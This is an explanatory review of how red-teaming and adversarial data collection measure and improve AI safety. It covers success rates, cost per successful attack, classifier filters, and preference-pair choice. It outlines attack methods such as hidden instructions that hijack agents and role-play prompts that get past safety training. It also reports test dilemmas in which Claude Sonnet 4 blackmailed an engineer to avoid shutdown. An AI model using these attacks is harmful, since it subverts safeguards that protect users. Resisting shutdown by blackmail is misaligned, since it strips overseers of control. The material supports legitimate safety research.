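Planted errors test whether a grader notices flaws that someone has already thought of. To find out how easily people can make a system fail in other ways, developers have adversarial labellers attack it, and measure what share of attempts succeed and how much work each success takes.

### What the two measures count

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of chats, because contestants could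 try an attack several times before submitting it.

A low success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The paper also reports that models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours after one query, and that most models did so for close to 100% after ten. Independent tries would give roughly this result, since an attack that works 20% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

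Neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary use. Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x, q(x) the share of ordinary inputs that are x, and a(x) the share of attackers' inputs that are x. Then

- failure rate in ordinary use = sum of q(x) × f(x) over all inputs
- attackers' success rate = sum of a(x) × f(x) over all inputs

Suppose a model always fails on one odd kind of request, which makes up one in a million ordinary requests but half of what attackers send. Attackers then succeed at least 50% of the time, while this weakness causes one failure per million ordinary requests. A model can also fail more often on ordinary requests than on attackers' requests, if it often mishandles routine questions that no attacker asks.

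The work per success has the same limitation. If an attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, a success takes t/p minutes on average, and both t and p depend on the attackers' skill and tools as well as on the system. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing two systems that the same people attack in the same way.

### A filter for injuries in fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to know whether adversarial training could make a system reliable enough to avoid even a single catastrophic failure. They used an injury to a character in a story as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

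A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier scored the new sentence for injury. If the score was above a cut-off, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times. The system failed if it let through a sentence that introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. They had deliberately included more injuries than usual, so about 10% of the snippets contained one. They then attacked the classifier in three ways:

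- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept paraphrases that the classifier still passed. This added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets using a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

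After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added. This kept the training set at 166,210 snippets, so differences between the classifiers can't come from the amount of data.

Contractors were supposed to submit a snippet only if they believed it contained an injury, but labellers marked just 46% of the handwritten training snippets as injurious. Counting every submission as a success would have given more than twice the real number of successes. The rejected submissions were still useful as examples of harmless text that resembled an attack.

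To compare the first classifier with the last, the researchers divided the time that contractors spent attacking each one by the number of successful attacks. In the main experiment, which used the tool, contractors attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was. A smaller experiment measured how long the attacks took without the tool. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

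| Minutes per successful attack | First classifier | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training about doubled the time attackers needed to fool the classifier, both with and without the tool. The increase without the tool is less certain, and could be a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. The measure also depends on the attackers' equipment, since the first classifier took 20 minutes to fool by hand and 13 with the tool.

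The attacks that succeeded against the last classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so the last classifier's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

The successful attacks also seemed to become milder. A researcher rated ten snippets per classifier for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that fooled the first classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the last had a character meet her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he had died at some point. This evidence is weak because one person rated only ten snippets per classifier, and the result also depends on what these contractors tried. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers fooled a classifier with a snippet in which a character's heart explodes "and he died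 instantly".

### Why two misses against three says little

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 snippets not selected for injury. Labellers found an injury in 2,447 of them. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these, and the one trained with only the handwritten attacks missed three.

These counts are too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, and three misses with a rate between about 0.03% and 0.36%. Even if adversarial training had halved the miss rate, the researchers would have expected misses to fall only from two to one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in separate random samples, they would have needed about 45 misses by the weaker classifier, which means labelling more than two million snippets for each classifier.

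The labels add more uncertainty. Two labellers judged every snippet in this test. They disagreed on 391, and a third person decided those. If a few of those decisions had gone the other way, the number of misses could have changed by more than the difference between the classifiers. The four classifiers missed only four different snippets, and the researchers thought that just one was clearly injurious. The last classifier caught that one but missed two others, including a remark that a man hadn't looked so good the last time someone saw him, which could have meant that he was drunk.

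All four classifiers were this reliable because the cut-off was extremely strict. The system rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, so it also rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless snippets. This hardly affected the quality of the stories. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones a little over 49% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no loss. A story can continue in many ways, so the system could write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be far less useful.

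The researchers then estimated how often the whole system would fail in ordinary use. Their estimates were 3.0 failures per 100,000 with the first classifier (95% interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 with the last (0 to 5.6). A simple calculation gives a similar rate for the first classifier. It accepted about 74.5% of the 97,586 harmless snippets, or roughly 72,700, along with the two harmful ones it missed, which is 2.8 failures per 100,000 accepted snippets. The researchers also gave more weight to openings that lead to more rejected sentences, because the system keeps trying until it has a continuation.

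At a failure rate of 3 per 100,000, someone reading the system's ordinary output would have to check about 33,000 sentences to find one failure. A contractor with the tool could produce a snippet that fooled the same classifier in 13 minutes. Deliberate search clearly finds failures much faster, but a doubling of the search time is no reason to expect half as many failures in ordinary use. The contractors could also write the final sentence themselves, including sentences that the story model would almost never produce.

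### Redwood's reassessment

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, later judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022). Redwood had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as Redwood could tell. The project fell well short of that, because adversarial training did not lower the failure rate on random samples or remove blatant failures. Ziegler also expressed regret that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive.

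A follow-up check suggested that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. When Redwood tested it at a normal cut-off of 50%, it called more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set harmless, although labellers had marked most of them as injurious. The post attributes this to the model's small size and the small number of adversarial examples. A colleague also took only about 40 minutes to write a blatantly violent snippet that got past the strict cut-off.

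dmz puts part of the problem down to the instructions. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they naturally wrote borderline cases, and the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. Rewarding contractors for the severity of the injury would have produced different data. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. With small batches and frequent retraining, as in the loops that Dinan, Vidgen and their colleagues ran, those tricks might have stopped working and forced contractors to look elsewhere.

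The post also raises doubts about the doubled search times, because the classifier may have learned to flag text with telltale signs of Redwood's attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. The slower attacks without the tool don't rule this out, because the training data also contained handwritten attacks. A stronger test would have used new attackers with a method that played no part in training.

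Redwood's project is weak evidence against adversarial training, because its classifier was small and its procedure had known faults. Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. The project does show that a team can double the time needed for an attack and still have no evidence of fewer failures in ordinary use.

### Attacking twelve versions of a chatbot

With a chatbot, people often disagree about whether an attack has succeeded at all. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

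- a plain language model, given one example conversation so that it would act as an assistant
- the same model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- the prompted model with rejection sampling, which showed workers the best two of 16 replies
- a model trained with RLHF

The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking. Nearly half the attempts, 17,739, were on the largest prompted model, because they also needed comparisons to train their reward models. The other eleven models received between 1,151 and 3,081 attempts each.

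The researchers measured success in two ways. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation, and on average they reported succeeding about 35% of the time. A reward model also scored every reply, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation as a measure of the worst harm.

Rejection sampling made the models particularly hard to break on both measures. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' tendency to be evasive. Attacks can have a low success rate against a chatbot that handles them well or one that avoids saying anything useful, so a developer also has to measure how the chatbot responds to ordinary requests.

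The study's best-known finding, that RLHF models became harder to break as they grew while the other types did not, rests only on the reward model's scores. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The RLHF models had been trained to raise that same score, so the larger ones may have behaved better, or they may only have learned to score higher without behaving better, as happened late in Bai and colleagues' training. The trend with size is therefore less certain than the advantage of rejection sampling, which also appeared in the workers' ratings.

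In Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed set of test prompts, including examples of good behaviour in a model's prompt reduced toxic replies, but workers found the model with these examples no harder to attack successfully than the model without them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the test prompts were less adversarial than people in conversation, who can change their approach after each reply.

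To find out whether other people agreed about success, the researchers took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each conversation. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. Counting ratings of 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure raised it to 0.49. If people call 35% of attacks successful, two people judging at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), while a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agree about 77% of the time. Leaving out the attacker raised kappa to at most 0.55, so the reviewers also disagreed with each other. A small difference in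 success rate between two models could therefore arise because different people judged them.

The workers may also have lacked the knowledge to judge whether some of their attempts had succeeded. Someone who gets a model to describe a dangerous procedure needs to know the subject to tell whether the procedure would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggest asking specialist organisations to test models in such areas.

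### What a crowd finds and what it misses

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better at the task than others. To check whether these differences had distorted their comparisons, the researchers adjusted for each worker's ability, the harmfulness of what they were trying to elicit, and the platform that had recruited them. The main results held. This adjustment can make the comparison between models fairer, but the data still lacks the attacks that a wider group of people would have tried.

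Some workers used templates. They asked for an insulting term that began with a certain letter and referred to a certain group, then changed the letter or the group and asked again. Most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by repeating an attack than by inventing a new one. A template that works 500 times adds 500 successes but may reveal only one weakness. It also raises the rate of successful attacks on whichever model the worker happens to be attacking.

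The same problem arises with AI agents. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may consist of the same attack repeated. A developer can remove near-duplicates, as the organisers of the 2026 contest did, or count distinct weaknesses instead of successful attacks. Both methods require someone to decide when two attacks are the same, which is easy when they share a template and much harder when they are conversations that share only a general strategy.

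Even a large crowd can miss whole kinds of attack. The models were trained on Python code as well as ordinary text, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. Anthropic's own staff, who knew things about the system that the hired attackers didn't, tested it informally and found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the released data. One was to ask the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, which used its helpfulness to get around its safety training. Similarly, a Redwood researcher with inside knowledge of the system produced a more blatant failure than its contractors typically did.

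The instructions may have contributed. Ganguli and colleagues gave workers a short list of example topics and otherwise let them attack the model however they liked, to encourage creativity. Adding code to the list might have prompted attacks on code, but a longer list might also have kept workers from trying topics that weren't on it.

The study's crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attempt. They rated 35% of their attempts successful, so each success cost about $4.40. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold, which would bring the cost per success to $44 or more. This counts all successes, including template attacks, so the cost per new weakness was higher.

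### Asking workers to break one rule

DeepMind reduced the ambiguity about what counts as success by giving workers a narrower task. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow a list of rules, such as not making threats. The researchers named one rule and asked workers to make Sparrow break it, rather than to provoke harm in general. Other raters then judged whether Sparrow had broken that rule.

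People agreed more often about specific rules than about a general rule against harm, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.53 and 0.37 respectively. Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently. The results are also easier to use, because a developer who learns that a model often breaks one rule knows what to work on. Assigning rules to workers also spreads the search across topics, since they can't all choose the easiest one.

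When workers attacked it this way, Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that the original model broke them about three times as often under similar attacks, which would be roughly 24%. As with Redwood's filter, comparing the two systems is more informative than either figure alone. The 8% can't be compared with the 35% in Anthropic's study, because workers in that study could choose any topic and judged their own success.

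Testing against a list of rules can miss harms that no rule mentions. Glaese and colleagues looked for such harms and found new ones in 19 of 566 dialogues, or about 3%. The rules therefore seem to have covered most of the harms these workers could provoke, but the workers may have missed some for the same reasons that the people who wrote the rules did. A developer can use both kinds of instruction, naming specific rules to measure progress and asking for open-ended attacks to find rules to add.

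### Hundreds of thousands of queries for a handful of successes

Later exercises have tested systems that are much harder to break, and a whole programme may find only a few serious failures. In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype over two months. An attack counted as a full success only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. This strict definition makes successes much rarer than in Ganguli and colleagues' study, where an offensive reply could be enough.

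*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later rounds with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, as graded by a language model. The table covers three of the systems tested. The first judged requests and replies separately, the second judged each reply together with its request, and the third added a first check that used little compute, so that only about 10% of traffic needed a full one.

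| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Joint check | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Joint check in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The joint check appears twice as hard to break as the separate ones, but the counts are again very small. If the two systems were equally strong, red-teamers would still have found two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the second system about a quarter of the time, given how many queries each received. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the queries as independent, when one person may send thousands while refining a single idea.

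The two measures also give different results for the joint systems. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate per query in both, but the average discovery time was shorter for the two-stage system, at 33 hours, than for the single joint check. The researchers had changed the questions and the payment scheme in between, so the shorter time doesn't necessarily mean the two-stage system was weaker.

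Discovery time also differs from Redwood's measure, which included the time contractors spent without finding anything. Suppose ten people attack a system, nine of them give up after 50 hours each, and one succeeds after 27. The discovery time is 27 hours, but the labour per success is 477 hours. Reporting only the discovery time makes the system look easier to break than it was for a typical attacker. The labour per success may give false reassurance if the system's real attackers are as skilled as the one who succeeded.

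Anthropic then combined several kinds of classifier in a final system. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no participant found a single attack that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If all those hours went into this system and successes came at a steady rate, a true rate of one success per 570 hours would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 1,700 hours. The final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, so it did not resist attacks by blocking many harmless requests, as Redwood's filter had.

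Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that fully broke the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find one reflected the limits of the people searching as well as the strength of the system, as it had with Redwood's contractors and Ganguli and colleagues' crowd.

Public contests are one way to reach more skilled attackers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who can break leading companies' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 such competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The company uses attacks from the competitions to test new models. For requests about chemical weapons, the tracker puts the chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7%. At that rate, at least one of ten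 independent attempts would succeed about 44% of the time, but real attempts aren't independent because an attacker can learn from each failure. A fixed collection of old attacks also can't adapt to a new model as a person would.

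## Adversarial and ordinary collection compared under controlled conditions

A developer who pays people to attack a model could spend the same money on ordinary data. To find out which kind of data produces the better model, researchers have to collect both, with similar workers and the same task, and compare the models trained on each set. The cleanest of these experiments use two tasks that don't involve harmful replies: question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and natural language inference, in which it judges whether a statement follows from a passage.

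Some of the results should carry over to preferences about harm, especially those about how people write when they earn a bonus for fooling a model and what happens when researchers keep only the attempts that worked. The effects may differ in size, because a question about a passage usually has one right answer, while people often disagree about harm. The models in these experiments also failed on many ordinary questions, so ordinary collection already supplied plenty of hard cases, whereas it supplies very few harmful replies.

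### One round against a fixed model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, the language model behind Dinan and colleagues' detector, and another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model. The third wrote questions with no model to fool. All three groups saw passages from the same pool, which contained the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Workers wrote five questions per passage and marked the answers in the text. The study had 741 question writers and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

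All workers earned $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay.

For each passage, the researchers counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. They built three training sets with that number of questions per passage. The first contained the questions that had fooled the model, the second a random sample of all the adversarial questions, and the third a random sample of the ordinary questions. Comparing the two adversarial sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

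The table shows results for RoBERTa, a stronger model based on BERT, after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. No worker had tried to fool RoBERTa. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the model's answer exactly matched the marked answer. The last row averages its scores on 12 existing datasets from other sources, such as news, textbooks and biomedical articles.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
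|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Sample of all adversarial questions | 64.9 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| 12 outside datasets, average | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored about six points higher on such questions than RoBERTa trained on ordinary data, but about six points lower on ordinary questions. It also scored between six and ten points higher on three older sets of adversarial questions that other researchers had collected. It did worse on 11 of the 12 other outside datasets. The exception was DROP, a test of numerical reasoning that was also collected adversarially.

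BERT itself benefited even less. After training on the questions that had fooled it, it scored 34.4 on new questions of that kind, compared with 33.6 after training on ordinary data. On ordinary questions it scored 47.5, compared with 68.6 after ordinary training. The loss was much larger relative to the gain than it was for Dinan and colleagues' detector.

Most of the damage came from discarding the failed attempts. When trained on a sample of all the adversarial questions, including those that failed, RoBERTa kept 5.1 points of its 6.3-point gain on questions that fooled BERT, and its average on the outside datasets was only 1.3 points below the average with ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

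One likely reason is that selecting questions the model gets wrong also selects questions with wrong labels, as in Shirali and colleagues' analysis. If a worker marks a wrong answer as correct, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled. If 5% of questions are mislabelled in this way and the model gets 70% of the others right, about 15% of the questions that appear to fool it are mislabelled. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded everything by writers who made too many errors, but many faulty questions could have remained.

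Keeping only the questions that fool the model also narrows the range of questions. In test sets of about 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the sample of all adversarial questions and 50 among those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to ask about other things. A model trained only on questions that fooled BERT therefore gets few examples of a common kind of question.

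Mixing in older data helped. The researchers added each new set to the 23,100 questions they had used to train the original models, and trained RoBERTa again:

| Training data | Questions that fooled BERT | 12 outside datasets, average |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 7.3 | 46.6 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Plus a sample of all adversarial questions | 47.6 | 47.0 |
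| Plus ordinary questions | 41.5 | 47.7 |

Adding only the successful adversarial questions made RoBERTa worse on outside data than adding nothing. Adding the unselected adversarial questions gave it almost the full gain on questions that fooled BERT, and it scored less than a point lower on outside data than it did with ordinary questions added. For a developer, that is a better trade-off than the results without mixing would suggest.

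These comparisons use equal numbers of questions rather than equal budgets. Workers wrote roughly 50,000 questions against BERT, and about 13,600 of them (27%) fooled it. An ordinary question cost $0.15 in pay, and an adversarial one cost about $0.19 including bonuses. Each question that fooled BERT cost about $0.70, nearly five times as much as an ordinary one, because the researchers also paid for the failed attempts. On an equal budget, the questions that fooled BERT would have compared even less favourably with ordinary ones.

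### Twenty rounds against a model that keeps improving

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round and never updated the models that workers attacked. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when collection continues beyond one round. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, on varied subjects. Workers wrote statements that were either definitely true according to the paragraph or not definitely true.

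Three groups each produced 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. The ordinary group had no model to fool. The second group tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything that group had written so far. At least three other workers checked every statement, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement, which left between 6,900 and 7,700 statements per group.

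For the main test, the researchers and five invited experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool. They dropped 21 that crowdworkers often got wrong. People judged the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Its advantage then disappeared as the accuracy of the model trained on it levelled off, while the adversarial groups' data kept improving the model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the group with the updated opponent was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on data from the group with the fixed opponent scored in between, and all the differences were statistically significant.

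The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer accidental clues to the label. When Wallace and colleagues trained a classifier on the statements without the paragraphs, it predicted 75.4% of the ordinary labels correctly, compared with 69.7% for the group with the updated opponent. People who write hundreds of statements fall into habits, and a model can learn to predict labels from those habits without using the paragraph. Writers who see the model's answers find out when a habit no longer causes errors.

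Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it, so ten adversarial rounds cost about as much as 20 ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues judged the smaller adversarial set to be the better value, since accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off. For a budget that covers only a few rounds, however, ordinary data is clearly the better value, because it gave better results per statement at about half the price.

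### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kaushik and colleagues' main tests used outside datasets containing unfamiliar kinds of text, while Wallace and colleagues' used expert statements about the ten paragraphs used in training. When Wallace and colleagues also tested on two outside datasets, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model they had started from. So neither study found that adversarial data helps a model with unfamiliar material in general.

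The amount of data per passage also differed. Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues' had about 700 statements per paragraph by the end. A model trained on only a few hard examples per passage may have too few ordinary ones to learn from. Hundreds of hard examples can cover most of what someone might ask about a paragraph, so adding ordinary ones mostly repeats material already covered in training.

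Wallace and colleagues also kept every statement that passed the checks, whether or not it had fooled the model. In this respect their data resembles Kaushik and colleagues' unselected adversarial questions, which did nearly as well as ordinary ones on outside data. Updating the model under attack helped, but it can't fully explain the adversarial groups' lead, because the group that attacked a fixed model also overtook the ordinary group.

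Part of the advantage depended on which model was trained on the data. The workers had attacked versions of RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same statements, it scored 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data from the group whose opponent was updated. The gap shrank from more than five points to less than three. Developers who reuse attacks on an old model can expect a similar loss, though its size for chatbots is unknown.

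Wallace and colleagues' design may be a fair model for a narrow safety problem, such as one rule a chatbot must not break. A developer can collect hundreds of attacks on that rule, keep the attacks that fail, and update the chatbot between rounds. A developer who wants to cover every kind of harm is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' situation, with a few examples spread over many topics.

### How bad the rejected reply should be

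In preference data, adversarial labellers mostly change the rejected reply in each pair, by supplying worse replies than ordinary labellers would see. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Some want the largest possible gap in quality between the two replies, and others prefer pairs that differ only slightly.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested many sizes of score gap between the better and worse reply in a pair. They sampled 200 replies to each prompt from a language model and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they kept the best reply, the worst, and the five closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven replies give 21 pairs of a better and a worse reply. The researchers used DPO to train four models on each kind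 of pair, giving 84 trained policies.

They measured success by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a policy's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The best results usually came from pairing a reply two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the best reply with the worst. When the rejected reply was one standard deviation above average, and so nearly as good as the preferred one, the win rate was 34.6%.

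Pairs of the best and worst replies had the lowest training loss but gave worse results, which suggests overfitting. One possible reason is that the worst of 200 replies is often obviously bad, for example garbled, so the policy can tell it from the best reply without learning much about quality. If scores follow a normal curve, the worst of 200 is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below average, so the better choice of rejected reply was still very poor. The exact position probably doesn't matter much, since Xiao and colleagues' practical recipe worked well using the worst of five random replies, which on the same assumption is only about 1.2 standard deviations below average.

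The preferred reply may matter more than the rejected one. For *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to rank five replies to each of about 41,600 prompts, then trained a language model on different pairs of those replies. Before this training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. When the best reply was always preferred, the win rate ranged from 33.6% with the second-best reply rejected to 36.5% with the worst rejected. When the worst reply was always rejected, it ranged from 25.8% with the second-worst reply preferred to 36.5% with the best preferred. Changing the preferred reply therefore had nearly four times as much effect as changing the rejected one.

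Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain this. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies to a prompt are independent draws, with w(y) the probability that reply y comes up as the preferred one and l(y) the probability that it comes up as the rejected one. The policy that minimises the DPO loss gives reply y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × (w(y) / l(y))^(1/β)

where π_ref is the policy before training and β is DPO's constant. Take β = 1 and a bad reply that makes up 1% of the preferred replies. If it makes up 30% of the rejected ones, training multiplies its weight by about 0.03. If it makes up 60%, the factor is about 0.02. Either way, it nearly disappears, so adding more copies of it to the rejected side achieves little.

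The same formula shows when adversarial collection could still help. If a failure is so rare that it appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected replies, the ratio is 0/0 and the comparisons contain no information about it. Even a few examples from an adversarial labeller would provide some. Pan and colleagues varied how bad the rejected replies were, but didn't test whether it helps to include a failure that would otherwise be missing.

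Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected replies dominate the DPO loss, and that DPO therefore often fails to make preferred replies more likely. They propose limiting the rejected reply's influence. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because a low loss doesn't show what the policy writes instead of the rejected reply.

Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues measured harmfulness. *Negating Negatives* did, and found that the human-preferred replies added almost nothing. But many of those replies were probably unsafe, so better ones may still matter for safety. If they do, a developer who spends the whole budget on finding worse replies would neglect the preferred replies, which have more influence on the result.

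### Training on cases like the test

The questions that Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote improved RoBERTa mostly on questions of the same kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in safety training at Anthropic. The study addresses whether a developer should respond to a successful attack by training on more cases like it. It doesn't test adversarial labelling, because its data came from language models and showed good behaviour.

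The attack was a set of fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three scenarios. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

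They then improved the answers by generating the transcripts with a model given extra instructions about ethics. These transcripts more often explained why the bad action was wrong, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. A larger set of 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cut it to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it removes the warning sign without fixing much of the underlying problem.

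In a different dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful answers. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as the 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas had. The model trained on them also had the best overall audit score among those the researchers compared.

The quality of the good answers also made a large difference with both kinds of data, as it did in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so the distance between training and test cases isn't the only explanation. A model had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, misbehaviour on the original test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

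A developer can make the same mistake by training on half of its labellers' attacks and testing on the other half. It may see a large improvement that doesn't extend to anything else. As with Redwood's classifier, a test with new attackers and a new method would be more informative.

### What a fixed budget buys

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no experiment that gave adversarial and ordinary labellers equal budgets and compared the safety preferences they produced. Some studies come close. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) compares standard preference training with versions that add a fixed attacker or one that keeps learning, but the attacker is a model. *DOG-DPO* (2026) compares ways of choosing 30,000 pairs from 259,000 safety comparisons, but those had already been collected and paid for.

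In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) matched budgets in dollars, but they tested human against machine-generated comparisons, and only for helpfulness and summarisation. They put the price of a human comparison at $1.30, so $1,000 buys 769. On helpfulness, two of their three models eventually did better with human data than with the best machine-generated data, but this took 10,000 human comparisons, or $13,000.

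That result depends heavily on the price. The $1.30 comes from Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming study, so it applies the cost of adversarial work to ordinary comparisons. It is roughly the total cost divided by the number of attempts, and each attempt was a conversation that could contain several comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates its cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. At those prices, 10,000 comparisons would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether their conclusions held only at prices between $1.00 and $1.60.

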